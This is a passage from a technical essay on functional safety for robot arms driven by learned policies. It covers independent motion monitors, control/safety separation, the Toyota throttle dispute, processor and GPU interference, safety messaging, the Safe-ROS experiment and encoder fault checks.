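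This is a clearer separation than ABB's, but the robot needs drives that support the protocol, and the safety controller needs its own model of the arm's geometry, which someone has to enter correctly and keep up to date. The drives and the monitor may still depend on the same encoders. Kendrion's PL e rating covers only the controller, so the sensors and drives need their own ratings.

### Checking the command or checking the motion

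A monitor can examine the policy's output before the arm acts on it, or examine what the arm is doing. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) calls this distinction important when engineers have to treat an AI system as a black box.

In the example arm, an output check would compare each new joint target with the last one. The policy sends 20 targets a second, so at 250 mm/s the tool may move up to 12.5 mm between targets. At full reach, that is about 0.7 degrees of rotation at the base. The check can reject a larger step before the arm moves, so there is no stopping distance to allow for.

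An output check relies on a prediction of what the rest of the robot will do. If two targets arrive late and the motion controller catches up by covering both steps at once, the arm may exceed the limit even though each target passed the check. The check also cannot detect a drive fault. It can limit a good policy too, because it discards any output it does not accept, even one better than a conventional controller's choice, as Winther and Fredriksen point out.

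A state check uses the measured position and speed. It catches a violation whether the policy, the motion controller or a drive caused it, and it does not restrict the policy until a violation occurs. However, by then the bad motion has already begun. If the arm accelerates from rest at 5 m/s², it passes 250 mm/s after 50 milliseconds. If the monitor and the power electronics take another 20 milliseconds to react, the tool will reach 350 mm/s before it starts to slow down.

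Winther and Fredriksen describe a way to reduce the number of stops. In every control cycle, a monitor decides whether the AI or an older, proven controller will run the system next. If the system also has an independent safety function, this switching affects only reliability. The designer has to show that the AI and the switching monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. Without an independent safety function, the designer has to show three things:

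- The monitor hands over control before the system enters an unsafe state.
- The older controller can keep the system safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail.

For a robot arm, the version with an independent safety function looks much easier to defend. An unrated output check can filter out most of the policy's bad targets, or hand over to a conventional planner, while a safety-rated state monitor enforces the limits. If the output check fails, the robot stops more often, but the safety claim does not depend on that check.

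### Four degrees of separation

The process industry has argued for decades about how separate control and safety systems should be. A chemical plant typically has one system that regulates temperatures and pressures and another that shuts the plant down if they become dangerous. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) sorts such plants into four architectures. The last column of the table suggests the nearest robot equivalent of each.

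| Architecture | What the control and safety systems share | Nearest robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing: separate logic, inputs and outputs, networks and engineering tools | A light curtain whose relay cuts the robot's power without using any data from the robot |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | A monitor with its own joint sensors that only reports its status to the robot controller |
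| Integrated | A network, and often the engineering workstation | An external safety controller such as Kendrion's |
| Common | The logic unit, sometimes with separate processors inside it | ABB's SafeMove and probably FANUC's Dual Check Safety |

The advantage of an air gap is that the separation is obvious. The two systems often come from different suppliers with different design teams, which gives some assurance against shared errors even before any analysis. The 61508 Association nevertheless calls the air gap a "legacy concept". The main obstacle for a robot is that an air-gapped speed monitor would need its own sensors on every joint and its own way to tell which tool is on the arm. An interfaced design needs the same sensors, but its data link lets operators see the safety system's status alongside everything else. The link is usually too simple to route traffic from other networks,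 which limits what an attacker can do with it.

Integrated systems give up some of this separation for convenience. The safety logic still has its own hardware, so heat, fire or electrical interference is less likely to damage both systems at once, and technicians can identify and lock the safety equipment. The shared network needs firewalls, and a shared workstation needs access controls.

A common architecture uses the least hardware, but its maker has to deal with shared failures explicitly, typically by using different kinds of hardware and software and having an outside body certify the result. The Association accepts that a common architecture may have advantages in some circumstances but warns that it may need significant extra technical and organisational measures. In a robot the advantages are considerable, because the controller already has the joint positions and arm geometry.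 ABB includes the safety controller as standard.

All four architectures come with third-party certificates to IEC 61508, so a certificate does not tell a buyer how separate a system is.

The Association also gives reasons for separation other than hardware faults, including that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. The difference is even greater with a learned policy, which its developers may retrain every few weeks while the safety limits stay the same for years. If one engineer can load both from the same workstation, they could change a limit by mistake during a routine policy update. ABB allows only users with a special permission to load a safety configuration. FANUC relies on its four-digit code, which is 1111 by default. The Association recommends going further by using separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate teams, for control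 and safety.

### The Toyota throttle dispute

The electronic throttle in Toyota's cars is a well-documented test of these ideas. After drivers reported cars accelerating on their own, the US road safety regulator NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronics, mainly in the 2005 Camry. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes a main processor that reads the accelerator pedal and opens the throttle, and a monitor processor that can cut power to the throttle motor. The pedal has two sensors. Each processor has its own clock and its own watchdog, a timer that resets a processor if it stops responding. Both processors must agree before the motor can open the throttle.

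The main processor and the monitor share an input, which weakens the redundancy. Both pedal signals enter through a converter on the monitor's chip, which passes them on to the main processor. The computer scientist Philip Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, calls this a single point of failure, because a fault in the converter could give both processors the same wrong reading. In the alternative he describes, each processor reads one pedal sensor and one throttle sensor directly, and the two compare results.

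Koopman and the software engineer Michael Barr were expert witnesses for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in 2007. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* sets out the findings of an 18-month review of Toyota's source code. Barr alleged that a single software task on the main processor both calculated the throttle opening and ran the fail-safes. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open while the rest of the engine software ran normally, and the watchdog would not react. In a test that reproduced this failure, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph went past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

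Barr also alleged that the monitor processor could not reliably catch this failure. Three of its checks covered only the stage between the throttle command and the motor, and used no independent information about what the driver wanted. Like SafeMove's drive check without the limit check, they would pass a wrong command if the motor followed it accurately. Another check could respond when the driver pressed or released the brake. But a driver already braking when the task stopped had to lift their foot completely off the pedal to trigger it, which few people would do in a runaway car.

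The official findings were more favourable to Toyota. NASA's team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path that could cause the main processor to malfunction and open the throttle without the monitor detecting it, and found none. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the investigators had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration, and Toyota described the system as "well-designed and well-tested".

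Barr replied that NASA had worked with incomplete information. NASA never received the monitor processor's source code, and it believed that the main processor's memory had error correction, which the 2005 car lacked. A Toyota engineer testified that Toyota did not receive the monitor's code from its supplier either. According to Koopman, Toyota's expert argued at the trial that no realistic electronic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and said that restarting the car erased the evidence. In October 2013 the Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and a year later it still denied that the throttle system was flawed.

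The cause of the crash remains disputed, but the two sides disagree mostly about how likely the main processor is to malfunction without the monitor detecting it, and less about the architecture. In NASA's own account, both pedal signals pass through the monitor's chip. The account also lists no system-level protection against a main-processor malfunction that the monitor misses, which leaves the driver to brake, shift to neutral or switch off the engine. A designer's claim of independence should not depend on showing that such a malfunction is unlikely.

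A robot's monitor can enforce a fixed limit of 250 mm/s without evidence of anyone's intention, so its task is easier than that of Toyota's monitor in this respect. A wide-open throttle is correct when the driver wants to accelerate, so Toyota's monitor needs its own evidence of the driver's intention. Barr proposed resetting the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing, and said that the monitor already had the signals it needed. But if the robot may go faster when nobody is nearby, its monitor needs a signal showing whether the area is empty, and that signal must come through a safety-rated input that the task controller cannot change.

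## Freedom from interference on shared processors and networks

A program that shares a computer with the monitor can disable it without sending the arm a bad command. Suppose the example arm's policy, motion controller and monitor all run on one computer. In every 4-millisecond cycle, the monitor has to read uncorrupted limits from memory, get enough processor time, obtain the encoder readings and deliver a stop signal if the arm has broken a limit. Other software can interfere with each step.

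*Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) explains that IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard, requires all functions on a shared platform to meet the highest safety integrity level among them unless they are independent. The designer has to demonstrate independence in both space (memory) and time, and show that the system can control any violation. A large neural policy cannot meet such a level, so it can share a platform with the monitor only if the two are independent.

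### Memory, processor time, devices and messages

The simplest interference is a stray write, such as one that changes the monitor's speed limit from 250 to 2,500 mm/s. Memory protection hardware prevents it by checking every access against a table of permissions and halting any program that reaches outside its own area. However, the kernel, the core of the operating system, fills in that table and can change it. Linux runs most device drivers inside the kernel, so a faulty camera driver can overwrite any program's data. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, from the Linux Foundation's ELISA project, catalogues such cases. Graphics processors and network cards also write to memory directly, so they need a separate permission unit. Memory protection can't stop the task controller from writing a wrong tool offset into an area that the designer has opened to it.

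A program can also starve the monitor of processor time, for example by looping forever at high priority. Fixed time slots prevent this. The scheduler might reserve the first millisecond of each 4-millisecond cycle for the monitor, whatever the other programs are doing. Most partitioned avionics systems divide the processor by time and the memory by space, according to *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021). A fixed slot doesn't guarantee how much work the monitor can finish in it.

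Programs use locks to take turns on a shared device. If the policy's software locks the encoder interface and then hangs, the monitor may wait forever. QNX's *Protecting Software Components from Interference in an ISO 26262 System* warns that testing can seldom detect or reproduce such deadlocks, because they depend on subtle timing. It is safer to give the monitor sole access to the device and have it send copies of the readings to other programs.

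On a network, a faulty program can corrupt messages, repeat old ones or send so many that no others get through. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* calls this flooding "babbling". Protected communication detects bad messages but cannot deliver good ones over a flooded network, so the receiver has to trigger a stop when expected messages don't arrive.

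The car industry combines these three defences, none of which can replace another. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists a memory protection unit for each partition's memory, a central watchdog for the order and duration of tasks, and end-to-end protection for messages between computers.

### Putting a hypervisor under both programs

A hypervisor is a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each one its own memory, processor cores and devices. A fault in the Linux kernel then stays inside Linux's partition. The hypervisor becomes safety-related, because an error in it could affect both the motion monitor and the task controller.

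*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypervisor on a single AMD chip that separated a neural network from the software that kept a pendulum balanced upright. Linux and the network had three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory. The monitor and a simple backup controller had one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and a small real-time operating system. Linux could not access the encoders or the motor. The monitor's side read the encoders, sent Linux the pendulum's state and collected the network's output. Every 2 ms, the monitor checked whether the backup controller could still recover the pendulum and whether the network's output was fresh, and the backup took over if either check failed.

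The team timed each step over 10,000 samples. The longest times for sensing, checking and exchanging data with Linux add up to about 13 microseconds, or 0.6% of the monitor's 2 ms. The round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, so the slowest response arrived 24 microseconds before the end of the 4 ms control period. At one sample per period, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, which is weak evidence about rare delays. But a late response does little harm in this design because the backup controller takes over. The safety claim depends on the 13-microsecond total, which is far below 2 ms.

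### What Annex F recommends and what the third edition changes

Annex F of IEC 61508-3 describes techniques for preventing interference between programs on a single computer. The annex is informative, meaning that it gives advice, and the binding requirement is elsewhere in the standard. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) quotes the annex's two central rules, which cover spatial and temporal interference. One element must not change data that another uses, and it must not make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or by locking a shared resource.

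For memory, the annex recommends hardware protection and separate address spaces. For time, it recommends fixed time slices, strict priorities and cut-offs for programs that overrun. It also covers the supporting software, such as the operating system, and ways to limit how much program modules depend on each other.

The third edition seems to leave this framework largely in place. IEC's 2025 draft keeps Annex F informative, with the same division into spatial and temporal independence. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by the consultancy Gofore, reports that the edition updates the techniques, but IEC (2026) does not list them among the significant changes to Part 3. One listed change should help, because designers will have to analyse software failures during architectural design, when they can still move the monitor to another processor.

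The larger change is a new part, IEC 61508-2-1, which explains in more than 100 pages how the standard applies to semiconductors. According to the certification company exida, it clarifies the restrictions on using standard chips in safety systems and introduces a new way to analyse redundancy within one chip.

### Contention for cache and memory

Annex F's rule about time fits a single-core computer better than a modern robot computer. The cores of a multicore chip usually share a large cache (fast memory for recently used data) and a path to main memory, often with a graphics processor (GPU) too. A program that reads a lot of data pushes other programs' data out of the cache and fills the queue for main memory. It can slow the monitor severely without overwriting anything, holding a lock or running on the monitor's core. Hypervisors with fixed assignments of cores and memory solve the spatial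 problem, as *SP-IMPact* (2025) notes, but contention for the cache and main memory remains a significant challenge.

In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured interference on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share 128 GB of memory. Four routine tasks, including obstacle mapping and stereo vision, ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower while the GPU generated text with a large language model. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same tasks did not slow down. Text generation uses memory much more heavily than these tasks do. A model with 8 billion parameters reads 15.2 GB from memory for each token (roughly a word) it produces, while the robotic tasks move at most 1.6 GB per run.

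Cutting the language model from 48 of the GPU's computing units to 8 barely reduced the slowdown. In one test, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines even though the GPU's models were paused whenever a robotic task was active. The pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass, which lasts about 70 ms for one token. A time slot on the processor has the same problem, because work already on the GPU continues during the slot. The DGX Spark also has no counters to show which programs are using the memory and no setting to cap each program's share.

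Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, works around this by giving each robotic job an allowance of GPU memory traffic:

allowance = (deadline − time needed alone) / delay per gigabyte of GPU traffic

If a job takes 40 ms alone and slows by 2 ms for each gigabyte the GPU moves, it can meet a 60 ms deadline only if the GPU moves no more than 10 GB while it runs. The model moves more than that for a single token, so Ripple splits the model's work into layers and releases a few at a time. Ripple was the only method tested that consistently kept missed deadlines within 2%. Navigation software can tolerate a 2% miss rate, but it is too high for a safety monitor, which would miss 720 deadlines an hour if it ran ten times a second.

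Dividing the cache between cores is a common alternative, with mixed results on NVIDIA's Orin robot chip. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) ran a vision program on one core and a memory-intensive program on another. Two of the cache divisions made the vision program slower than no division at all, probably because Orin has another, undivided shared cache. Moving the interfering program to a different cluster of cores left little or no slowdown. The monitor's placement on the chip can therefore matter more than how the cache is divided.

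### A monitor that falls behind

Suppose the example arm's monitor takes 1.8 ms of each 4 ms cycle to check the whole arm against many zones when nothing else is running. If it runs 1.7 times slower, the check takes 3.1 ms and still fits, but if it runs 2.5 times slower, the check takes 4.5 ms, which is 0.5 ms too long.

The consequences depend on how the programmer handled the overrun. If the monitor works through every reading in order, it falls another half-millisecond behind in each cycle. At 250 readings a second, it is 125 ms behind after one second of heavy GPU use. It still calculates every speed correctly, so nothing looks wrong.

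Now the policy sends a bad target, and the arm accelerates at 5 m/s² as before. With the usual 20 ms reaction, the tool would reach 350 mm/s and travel 12 mm before starting to slow. With the backlog, it reaches nearly 1 m/s and travels almost 100 mm. If the designer placed the boundary plane assuming a 20 ms reaction, the arm may overrun it.

A monitor that always takes the newest reading avoids the backlog, but it has to divide the change in position by the actual elapsed time. If it compares positions 8 ms apart and divides by 4 ms, it calculates twice the true speed and may stop the arm unnecessarily. In either design, an independent watchdog should stop the arm when a check overruns, so that contention reduces production time without disabling the safety function.

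A slowdown of 2.5 times is probably pessimistic for a simple speed check, because its data fit in a core's private cache. The pendulum monitor's running time would have to grow more than 150-fold, from 13 microseconds, to fill its 2 ms. Monitors that process camera or laser scanner data are much more exposed to interference.

Under aviation guidance, developers search for interference more systematically. AMC 20-193, on multicore processors, uses the term "interference channel" for any property of the platform that may cause interference between programs. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) explains that developers should assess each channel's effects, and add and verify countermeasures where those effects matter. Without robust partitioning, they should test the software on the real hardware with all the other programs in their final configuration. A learned policy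 retrained with more layers may send the same kind of joint targets but generate far more memory traffic, and developers would then need to repeat the timing tests. If the chip offers a hard cap on the policy's memory traffic, using it would keep the old evidence valid.

### From two external safety controllers to none

How much interference a designer has to rule out depends on where the monitor's two channels run. Texas Instruments (2022) describes three layouts. *Dual external safety controllers* covers the traditional one, in which two separate devices check the robot, each with its own data, clock and power paths, and the control software runs on a third chip. In *Single integrated safety controller*, one channel moves to a core inside the central computing or communication processor, and the other stays on its own silicon. *Dual integrated safety controllers* describes the fully integrated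 layout, which puts one channel in each of those two processors and saves the cost and board space of any extra controller.

| Layout | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|
| Two external controllers | The application chip cannot change the controllers' settings or falsify sensor data unnoticed |
| One channel integrated | The same, and application software cannot disrupt the integrated channel. The external channel can stop the robot alone |
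| Both channels integrated | Application software cannot disrupt either channel, and no single fault, message or software update can disable both |

In the middle layout, a single fault in the application chip could produce a wild command and disable the integrated channel at the same time. The external channel would still stop the arm, as Category 3 requires, but it would be the robot's only channel for this kind of demand. With both channels integrated, the arm's commands may pass through both chips. A malformed message could then crash the software on each chip and, if the partitions fail, affect both channels.

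To support integration, Texas Instruments lists chips with several types of core, including Arm's Cortex-A for large operating systems and Cortex-R5F for real-time work. The chips also have separate power and clock domains, hardware diagnostics and features for freedom from interference. Separate domains let a safety core keep running when an application core resets, but they do not prevent contention if both cores use the same memory. A real-time core works best with its own small memory for the monitor's program and data. The AMD chip in the pendulum experiment has four application cores and two real-time cores, and the monitor apparently ran on an application core. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a current robot computer, has the same memory size and bandwidth as the DGX Spark and also shares both between processor and GPU. Zhang and Ma did not test it, but they say the problem is not specific to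 the DGX Spark.

A designer could go further and put both channels on one chip. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 has an annex of techniques for justifying redundancy within a digital chip, and IEC is moving this material to the new semiconductor part. eeNews Europe's *functional safety for integrated circuits* expresses doubt that one chip can support a claim above SIL 3. Robots usually need SIL 2, so that limit alone would not rule out a single-chip monitor.

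### Safety messages on an untrusted network

Certifying every switch, cable and driver between a joint sensor and the monitor would be impractical, especially if ordinary motion commands use the same network. The "black channel" approach avoids this by assuming the network may do anything to a message and putting all the protection in certified software at the two ends. Gofore reports that the third edition of IEC 61508 includes this approach, for which designers previously had to consult separate standards.

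The sender adds its identity, a sequence number and a checksum calculated from the whole message. The receiver recalculates the checksum, which will almost always differ if a bit has changed. It uses the sequence numbers to detect missing, repeated or misordered messages. If no valid message arrives within a set time, the receiver stops the robot. With a timeout of 12 ms, the example arm could move 24 mm at its top speed of 2 m/s before the monitor reacted, so the designer has to add that distance to the safety margin.

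A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion thoroughly scrambled messages. If a drive sends 250 messages a second and a loose connector scrambles one in a thousand, the receiver gets 900 bad messages an hour and accepts bad messages at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a fifth of the highest dangerous failure rate that PL d allows. A receiver should therefore stop the robot when bad messages become frequent, instead of discarding them indefinitely.

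Slowly growing delays are harder to notice. If drives send a reading every 4 ms and an overloaded computer forwards one every 4.01 ms, the readings arrive in order, with valid checksums and well within the timeout. After a minute they are 150 ms old, and at top speed the tool is 300 mm from where the monitor places it. Timestamps from synchronised clocks let the monitor detect the delay. Alternatively, the monitor can send a changing number and measure how long the drive takes to return it.

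These measures protect a value only from when the sender calculates the checksum until the receiver verifies it. If an encoder gives the sender a wrong angle, the protocol will deliver that angle without detecting the error. If an uncertified driver verifies the checksum and then passes only the number to the monitor through shared memory, the protocol cannot detect corruption that occurs after the check.

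### Heartbeats that outlive their task

Many systems use a heartbeat, a short message sent at regular intervals, to show that a program is still running. Programmers often have a timer or a separate thread send it. The heartbeat then shows only that the timer or thread is running, and it can continue for hours after the limit check has stalled. Barr similarly alleged that one task in Toyota's throttle software could stop while the rest of the software kept resetting the watchdog.

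The limit check itself should therefore produce the evidence. In the example arm, it could add one to a counter after each completed comparison, and the watchdog could require the counter to rise by one every 4 ms. Including the reading's sequence number in the heartbeat would also reveal if the monitor keeps comparing the same frozen reading, which the counter alone would miss. A stronger test occasionally feeds the check an artificial speed of 300 mm/s and requires a "stop" output, which the arm's real stop circuit briefly ignores. This pause in protection must fit within the permitted reaction time.

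### The Safe-ROS experiment

These problems combined on a real robot in an experiment at the University of Manchester. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a monitor built for a small wheeled rover that inspects nuclear sites. The rover runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which programs exchange messages on named topics. A standard ROS package plans the route and issues velocity commands.

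The only requirement the monitor enforces is that the rover must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small program called an agent, written in a language designed for formal verification, reads the rover's laser scans and sends a stop message when an obstacle is too close. Another program, the interceptor, forwards velocity commands from the planner to the motors until a stop message arrives, then replaces them with zero-velocity commands.

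The team used a model checker, which explores every possible behaviour of a program, to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. They also proved that a model of the interceptor outputs zero velocity while a stop is in force and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. In simulation, the monitor often stopped the rover, even after the team adjusted the planner to avoid unsafe routes. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the rover's path, and it stopped every time.

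The proofs are valid but limited. The word "eventually" in them sets no time limit, because the model checker cannot express one. At 0.5 m/s the rover travels 50 cm in a second, so if it stopped a second late, it would satisfy the proof and still hit the obstacle. The agent also adds the belief that it has stopped as soon as it sends the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing time limit and add that stopping near a hazard may not be safe.

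A more basic problem is that the interceptor resumes forwarding commands when no new stop messages arrive. If the agent crashes, its connection drops or another program takes all the processor time, the interceptor receives no stop messages, just as when the path is clear. The proved model omits this behaviour and instead holds a stop until a message cancels it. It would be safer for the interceptor to let the rover move only while fresh "clear" messages kept arriving, because any of these failures would then stop the rover.

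The agent runs outside ROS and is written in a different programming language from the planner, which gives some protection against shared software errors. But both run on the same computer, on an operating system without safety certification. Benjumea and colleagues describe this as a compromise for a proof of concept and say that a final version should ideally use separate computers and redundant sensors. Moving the agent to its own computer would remove most of the interference, but the agent would still rely on the planner's laser scanner and the ROS program that converts the raw scans, so it would miss any obstacle that either one missed.

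## Independent sensing and the shared encoder

If the drives and the monitor share a joint-angle sensor, one fault in that sensor can cause a dangerous motion and stop the monitor from detecting it. Protection against interference cannot correct this, because the angle is already wrong when it leaves the sensor.

### How an encoder measures a joint

A typical encoder has a disc that turns with the motor shaft and carries a ring of fine marks. Light passes through the marks to detectors, which produce two voltages. The detectors sit a quarter of a mark spacing apart, so as the disc turns, one voltage follows a sine wave and the other a cosine wave. Electronics count the whole waves and use the two voltages to work out the position within a wave. The order in which the voltages rise gives the direction of rotation.

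With 2,048 waves per turn, one wave corresponds to 0.18 degrees of motor rotation. If the joint has a 100:1 gearbox, that is less than 0.002 degrees at the joint.

A resolver produces similar signals magnetically. An alternating current in one coil induces voltages in two others, with amplitudes proportional to the sine and cosine of the shaft angle.

The drive's servo loop, which continually corrects the motor current to follow the setpoints, needs these signals for position and speed. In a synchronous motor, the usual type in robot joints, the drive also needs them for commutation, the switching of current between the windings in step with the rotor's magnets. SICK's *HIPERFACE® Safety Integrationshandbuch* (2021), a manual for safety encoders, describes drives that take speed and commutation from the same sine and cosine signals.

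A monitor needs the same angles, but a second sensor in every joint costs money and takes up space, so FANUC's monitor uses only the sensors already in the motors. The drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE offers a similar arrangement. Its *1-encoder concept* describes how a single certified motor encoder supplies the speed, direction and position for the safety functions.

### A sensor that reads half the true speed

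Suppose the example arm is stretched out to one metre, and the encoder on its base joint starts to read half the true rotation. The policy commands a tool speed of 125 mm/s. The drive increases the motor speed until the encoder reading corresponds to 125 mm/s, at which point the tool is moving at 250 mm/s. The monitor uses the same encoder, so it also calculates 125 mm/s. If the policy commands 250 mm/s, the tool moves at 500 mm/s and the monitor still detects no violation.

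The position is also wrong. When the policy commands the base joint to turn 20 degrees, it turns 40, which carries the tool about 350 mm too far along its arc. The monitor calculates that the tool is at the commanded position, so the arm can cross the boundary plane without a stop.

In many drives, commutation would end this motion quickly. If the motor has five pairs of magnetic poles, a half-speed reading puts the current a quarter of a cycle out of step after the motor turns 36 degrees, or 0.36 degrees at the joint, and the motor then produces almost no torque. Designers cannot count on this, however. DGUV's *Do safe drive controls also require safe position encoders?* (2013), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that modern drives may at times run without using the encoder even when one is connected. An encoder fault then does not disrupt the machine quickly enough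 to be noticed.

### The sine-cosine check

The two encoder signals contain a simple test of their own, because at any angle α:

sin²α + cos²α = 1

If the sine signal reads 0.6 and the cosine signal 0.8, their squares are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, so the readings pass. If a fault halves the sine signal, the readings become 0.3 and 0.8, and the sum of squares falls to 0.73, which a strict check detects immediately.

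Real checks have to tolerate noise and variation between encoders, so many would let 0.73 pass at first. The encoder maker Kübler gives an example tolerance of ±0.5 on the sum. Rockwell Automation's *Encoder Considerations* limits the square root of the sum to between 0.7 and 1.3, for a nominal value of 1, and the square root of 0.73 is 0.85. Both checks catch the halved signal before the motor shaft turns another tenth of a degree, because the sum drops to 0.25 where the sine should peak. SICK's example limits are wider, at 50% and 150% of the nominal value, so a halved signal only just reaches the lower limit and might never cause a stop.

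The serious faults are those that stop the electronics from counting waves. A halved signal does little harm by itself, since the electronics still count every wave. According to Kübler, the largest error that can go undetected within its tolerance is 10% of a wave, which is under 0.02 degrees of motor rotation.

IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* (2021), the safety standard for encoders, works through a fault that a check on signal strength can miss. The encoder's two signals normally swing between −0.5 and +0.5 V. A single faulty component in an amplifier can shrink one signal to a fifth of its size and shift it upwards, so that it swings between 0.3 and 0.5 V. The combined signal strength, which is the square root of the sum of the squared voltages, then varies between 0.30 and 0.65 V. A check with limits of 0.25 and 0.75 V passes this at every angle. But the faulty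 signal no longer crosses zero, so the counter repeatedly goes one step forward and one step back as the shaft turns, and the monitor calculates a speed of zero however fast the joint is moving. Raising the minimum to 0.35 V, 70% of the normal strength, would catch this fault, and so would Rockwell Automation's separate test for shifted signals.

Adding a second processor and comparing the two results does not reveal a fault in the shared encoder's signals. Many monitors use a decoder chip that needs both signals to produce a count. According to DGUV's *Brauchen sichere Antriebssteuerungen auch sichere Positionsgeber?* (2017), an update of the earlier guide, a fault in either signal then gives both processors the same wrong speed, even if each has its own chip.

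The update also corrects the 2013 guide, which said that the sine-cosine check finds all dangerous component faults. The check cannot find swapped signals, because 0.8 and 0.6 pass in either order, even though swapping them reverses the measured direction. SICK rules out this fault by building its encoders without the switching component that could cause it.

### Signals that freeze at valid values

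If the readings stay at 0.6 and 0.8 while the joint moves, they pass the check indefinitely. This happens when the encoder's shaft breaks or its coupling comes loose, because the disc stops while the motor keeps turning. It can also happen if the encoder's electronics keep repeating an old value. IEC requires diagnostic measures to reveal any dangerous component failure in a safety encoder, and its examples include frozen values and a broken drive shaft.

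The effect of frozen encoder signals on the arm depends on the motor. SICK expects a synchronous motor to stop, because the drive no longer rotates the magnetic field. An asynchronous motor does not need the rotor's exact position and may keep turning, so SICK requires the drive to detect the frozen signals itself. Otherwise, the servo loop could respond to a zero-speed reading by increasing the current, while the monitor also reads zero.

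A joint that is meant to stand still is harder to protect. Siemens' *Safety Integrated* (2017), a manual for machine-tool controls, lists undetected encoder faults at standstill as a residual risk of systems with one encoder per axis. A broken shaft, loose coupling, loose encoder housing or single electrical fault can freeze the encoder signals at a valid level, and the monitor cannot detect this while the axis is stopped. The servo loop normally holds the axis in place, but Siemens says a vertical axis could sink unnoticed. In the example arm, the shoulder joint carries the weight of everything beyond it. If it sank at 5 degrees per second with the arm stretched out, the tool would fall at 87 mm/s while the monitor reported a standstill.

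Siemens says the electrical version of this fault affects only a few types of encoder, such as those that generate their signals with a microprocessor. It tells machine makers to include all these faults in their risk analysis. They can handle the electrical fault by choosing an encoder that generates its signals by analogue means or by fitting a second encoder. For the mechanical faults, they can show that the connection will not fail or fit a second encoder on a different shaft.

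### One encoder with two position values

The most compact remedy is a safety encoder that measures the angle twice. HEIDENHAIN's *Safety-Related Position Measuring Systems* (2022) describes encoders that generate two absolute positions independently and send both to the safety controller, along with error bits. The company offers these encoders for applications up to SIL 3 or PL e. According to HEIDENHAIN, one position value in its newer EnDat 3 system has high resolution and the other may be coarser. The safety controller compares the two values, and regular tests check that the encoder's fault detection still works.

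This comparison detects most electronic faults, including one frozen value or a damaged detector. It cannot detect a broken shaft, because both measurements come from the same disc. It also cannot detect a gearbox fault, because the gearbox lies beyond the motor shaft.

Some drives use a cheaper method, comparing an ordinary encoder's analogue signals with the digital position it also sends. Lenze's *Comparison of Hiperface and sin/cos position for additional monitoring* describes a check that runs every 128 milliseconds while the encoder turns at less than 100 rpm. With a 100:1 gearbox and a reach of one metre, 100 rpm corresponds to a tool speed of about 105 mm/s. The check can give early warning of interference, but it does not protect the example arm's limit of 250 mm/s because it would be inactive at that speed.

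IEC allows a Category 3 system to rely on one encoder, although the category's single-fault rule seems to rule this out. Diagnostics must detect every dangerous fault and bring the machine to a safe state before anyone is in danger, which IEC calls "ideal fault detection". Even then, the failure-rate calculation assumes only 99% diagnostic coverage.

The resulting dangerous failure rates can be low. SEW-EURODRIVE gives one of its safety encoders a PFH of 1.53 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on its own and 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ when mounted on a motor, which heats it. The example arm's tool speed depends on all six joints, so six motor-mounted encoders would contribute 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 30% of the highest rate that PL d allows.

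Sharing these encoders with the drives does not raise the PFH, because PFH already counts every dangerous failure of the monitor as an accident. A shared encoder is therefore acceptable as far as its certificate covers the possible faults, and the remaining danger comes from faults it leaves out.

### What a certificate assumes about the shaft and screws

A designer may leave a fault out of the calculation after showing that it is too unlikely to consider. This is called a fault exclusion, and the main one that single-encoder systems depend on covers the mechanical connection between the encoder and the motor. DGUV's guides conclude that even Category 2 systems normally need this exclusion, because there is no practical way to test whether the connection is intact.

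The IEC sets safety factors for these exclusions based on whether the connection relies on shape, such as a key in a slot, or on friction, such as a clamp.

| Connection | Fault to exclude | Safety factor with calculation and a test | Safety factor with calculation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Fatigue fracture | 2 (example for steel) | 5 |
| Friction | Slipping | 4 | 10 |

For example, if hard braking puts a torque of 1 N·m on a clamped encoder shaft, the clamp must hold 4 N·m if the maker has tested the design, or 10 N·m if the maker has only calculated its strength.

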